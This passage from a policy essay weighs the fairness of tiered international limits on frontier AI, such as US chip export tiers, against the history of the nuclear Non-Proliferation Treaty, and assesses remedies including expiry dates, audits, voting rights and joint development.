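Singh's complaints are common in disputes over countries' access to AI, though the word apartheid is rare. When the United States sorted countries into tiers for chip exports in January 2025, China's foreign ministry objected that AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy", according to Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025). Global Issues' *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (2025) quotes President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil as saying AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries". The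 South African entrepreneur Dewald van Staden's company had 275 software agents that stopped working after the cut-off of June 2026. In TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI*, he compares the order to rich countries' hoarding of Covid-19 vaccines.

The law student Shivam Kumar makes a legal case against the chip tiers in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026). He accepts that the United States may have good security reasons for its controls, but objects that countries in the middle tier had no real part in choosing the criteria, no right to an explanation and no forum for appeal.

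| Complaint | Nuclear treaty | American chip tiers of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal rules | Five members may keep nuclear weapons | 18 allies could buy almost freely, while about 120 countries faced caps |
| Rules made without those they bind | Other states won a promise of civilian help, but the superpowers insisted on two classes | Washington wrote the rule and invited comments |
| Inequality with no end date | Permanent since 1995 | Caps ran through 2027, but Washington withdrew the rule after four months |

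Inequality in AI could also become permanent without a treaty if the leader's advantage keeps growing, as The Indian Express' *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down* predicts. If a country accepted a lower tier for ten years, its position might then change little when the agreement ended.

Some objections are to a country's place in the tiers more than to the tiers themselves. Poland's digital minister called the 2025 rule "incomprehensible", according to The Himalaya Times. An ORF America analysis accepts controls on China but would extend them to another country only if there were evidence that it was helping China evade them. A supplier could answer such complaints by giving better reasons for its list, without abolishing the tiers.

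### What grievance has done to the nuclear treaty

Article VI of the NPT obliges the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that states must also bring these negotiations to a conclusion. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. But most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

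While the NPT had an expiry date, its non-nuclear-weapon members could threaten to let it lapse. They gave up that threat in 1995, before the nuclear-weapon states had delivered on their side of the bargain. They agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely as part of a package that called for a nuclear test ban by 1996 and a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The test-ban treaty has still not entered into force, and the zone does not exist.

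That unkept promise helped cause the failure of the 2015 review conference, where the United States blocked agreement over a proposed meeting on the Middle East zone. The 2022 conference failed after Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The third failure in a row came on 22 May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which Iran refused.

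Disarmament was also in dispute in 2026. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) says the deletions included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply a right to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and three other states complained that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that if they neglected their side of the treaty, they should not assume others would keep theirs.

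So far, the states without nuclear weapons have mostly stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. Many discontented members have remained in the NPT while also backing the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every state that joins. The 2017 treaty has 95 signatories, none of them nuclear-armed, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

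The fact that members have stayed in the NPT is weak evidence that they consider it fair. They gain security from their neighbours' restraint, and a state that left would appear to be planning a bomb. Leaving an AI agreement would cause less alarm, because a government could say it only wanted a competitive software industry. Most NPT members also never wanted nuclear weapons, whereas nearly every government wants better AI.

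Grievance seems to matter more when the nuclear-weapon states ask for new restrictions. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil rejected additions to the NPT's restrictions until those states made progress on their own disarmament, and it has not adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. An AI agreement would need new rules much more often, because its training limits would have to fall as methods improved. If members thought the regime was unfair, they might all stay in it but refuse the new limits, leaving it out of date within a few years.

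The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a less reassuring precedent. It limited Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan demanded equality, did not get it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Unlike most NPT members, Japan wanted the weapons its treaty denied it and could build them. China would be in a similar position under an American-led AI bargain, and France or South Korea might be later.

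### When unequal rights might be fair

A defender of two tiers could argue from three premises:

1. Unequal rights can be fair if they reduce a danger to everyone, including the states with fewer rights.
2. The favoured states must accept duties in return.
3. The states bound by the rules must have a voice in making them.

Singh challenged the premise about danger by asking why India's bomb would be dangerous if the five powers' bombs made them safer. One answer is that the danger grows with the number of possessors, even if newcomers are no more reckless. If each country with a frontier developer had a 2 percent chance a year of causing a global disaster, to use an invented figure, two such countries would create a yearly risk of about 4 percent. Five would create a risk of nearly 10 percent, so stopping three of them would make everyone safer.

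All the remaining risk would then come from the two favoured states. Stopping all five would remove that risk, so the premise supports two tiers over unrestricted development but not over an equal limit. A defender has to add that an equal limit is unattainable, and the main obstacle is the leaders' refusal. Talented people sometimes justify high pay by saying they would otherwise work less. The philosopher G. A. Cohen criticised this argument because the people making it are themselves what makes the inequality necessary. A leading AI state that cites its own refusal is open to the same criticism. It could fairly reply that it can't stop alone while a rival continues, but that argument fails once the rival offers to stop too.

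The leading states also have a commercial interest in excluding others. American companies sell the models that other states would promise not to develop, whereas the nuclear powers did not sell bombs. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* claims that most of the recent trade restrictions justified by security were meant to protect domestic industry, though it says it may be too soon to assume this of AI. A supplier could reduce suspicion of protectionism by publishing its evidence of danger, which Washington did not do when it cut off foreign users in June.

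The duties that leading states accept in return for others' restraint would have to address the danger the leaders themselves create. If an AI agreement copied the NPT and required inspections only of the restricted states, the most dangerous training would take place in data centres that nobody had a right to inspect. The duties would also need deadlines, which Article VI of the NPT lacks. American policy suggests that the United States is unlikely to accept such duties. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026) quotes the government's AI Action Plan as seeking "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and compares American offers of AI to a lease that the landlord can end.

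Poorer countries have had little voice in AI governance so far. A statement published by the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, 2025) described 118 countries as largely absent from the discussions. Most governments sent delegations to the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026, but that meeting could not bind the United States or China. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) objects to leaving the rules to "a handful of large economies alone".

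A nonproliferation bargain could make this problem worse. The Indian Express' *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* credits Homi Bhabha, who led India's early atomic programme, with understanding that only countries with their own capabilities can shape international rules. If he was right, a state that gave up developing frontier AI would also lose informal influence over how others used it, and would need formal votes to replace that influence.

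None of the three premises clearly holds for a bargain in which the United States simply continues while others stop. Negotiators could change the terms so that the premises hold, but each change has a drawback.

### What the remedies would cost

An equal limit on everyone, such as the ten-year pause that researchers proposed in October 2026, best answers the objection that the favoured states are creating the danger. It also requires the leading states, whose companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, to give up the most. If they refuse, the limit could end up like the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which binds only states that had none. Even if they joined, a ban on new training would leave them with the best existing models and most of the chips, so other members would still want access.

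The leaders give up less if a limit is temporary. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke recommends a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. That would let members respond if an outsider began to catch up.

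The safety risk of an expiry date is that the limit might end before anyone knew how to develop more capable systems safely. Finke warns that companies could spend the final years preparing to race and lobby against renewal. His proposal would limit all its members, but an expiry date would be especially useful to lower-tier states in an unequal agreement, which could demand proof that they had received the promised benefits before renewing. Their leverage would be limited because expiry would restore a state's right to train frontier models but would not bring back the engineers it had lost.

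The agreement could also let states change tier. The NPT offers no such path, because it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a bomb before 1967. An AI agreement could license any state whose developers passed a common set of safety audits, and suspend any state whose developers failed, including the United States. The same rule would then apply to every state. But more countries might qualify, and with the invented numbers each new one would add nearly two percentage points to the yearly risk. States would also have a reason to keep frontier programmes running so they could apply. The leading states might refuse to join if they could lose their own licences by failing an audit.

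Giving recipients votes would answer the complaint that they lack a voice, but it would slow decisions somewhat. Kumar points to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced a Western Cold War export-control body in 1996. It admitted more states, published its control lists and reviewed them regularly. But it works by consensus, which has let Russia effectively block new controls on advanced chips and other emerging technologies since 2022. A double majority like the ozone fund's would prevent a single state from doing this. Recipients could vote this way on how to distribute benefits and which audits to require, while a smaller technical body kept the power to halt a dangerous training run immediately.

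Joint frontier development would do the most to end dependence, because members would own the models together. A single project could also slow down for safety work without losing to a competitor. Finke rates this remedy as easy to verify but rates it poorly on precedent and on protecting national sovereignty. The project might become more powerful than any of its members, and a state whose participation was essential could hold up all the others. In 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. American and Chinese companies would have to surrender their most valuable work, and each additional government with access to the weights would increase the risk of theft.

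The leaders would probably accept a fixed term, inspections of their data centres and votes over benefits more readily than other remedies. These remedies would leave the rules unequal, so their value depends on how much governments care about having a say and about how long the inequality lasts. Negotiators could test this by offering several possible members a choice between two drafts, one with more chips and one with fewer chips but a vote and an expiry date. If most chose the extra chips, complaints about legitimacy would matter less to the bargain than speeches suggest.
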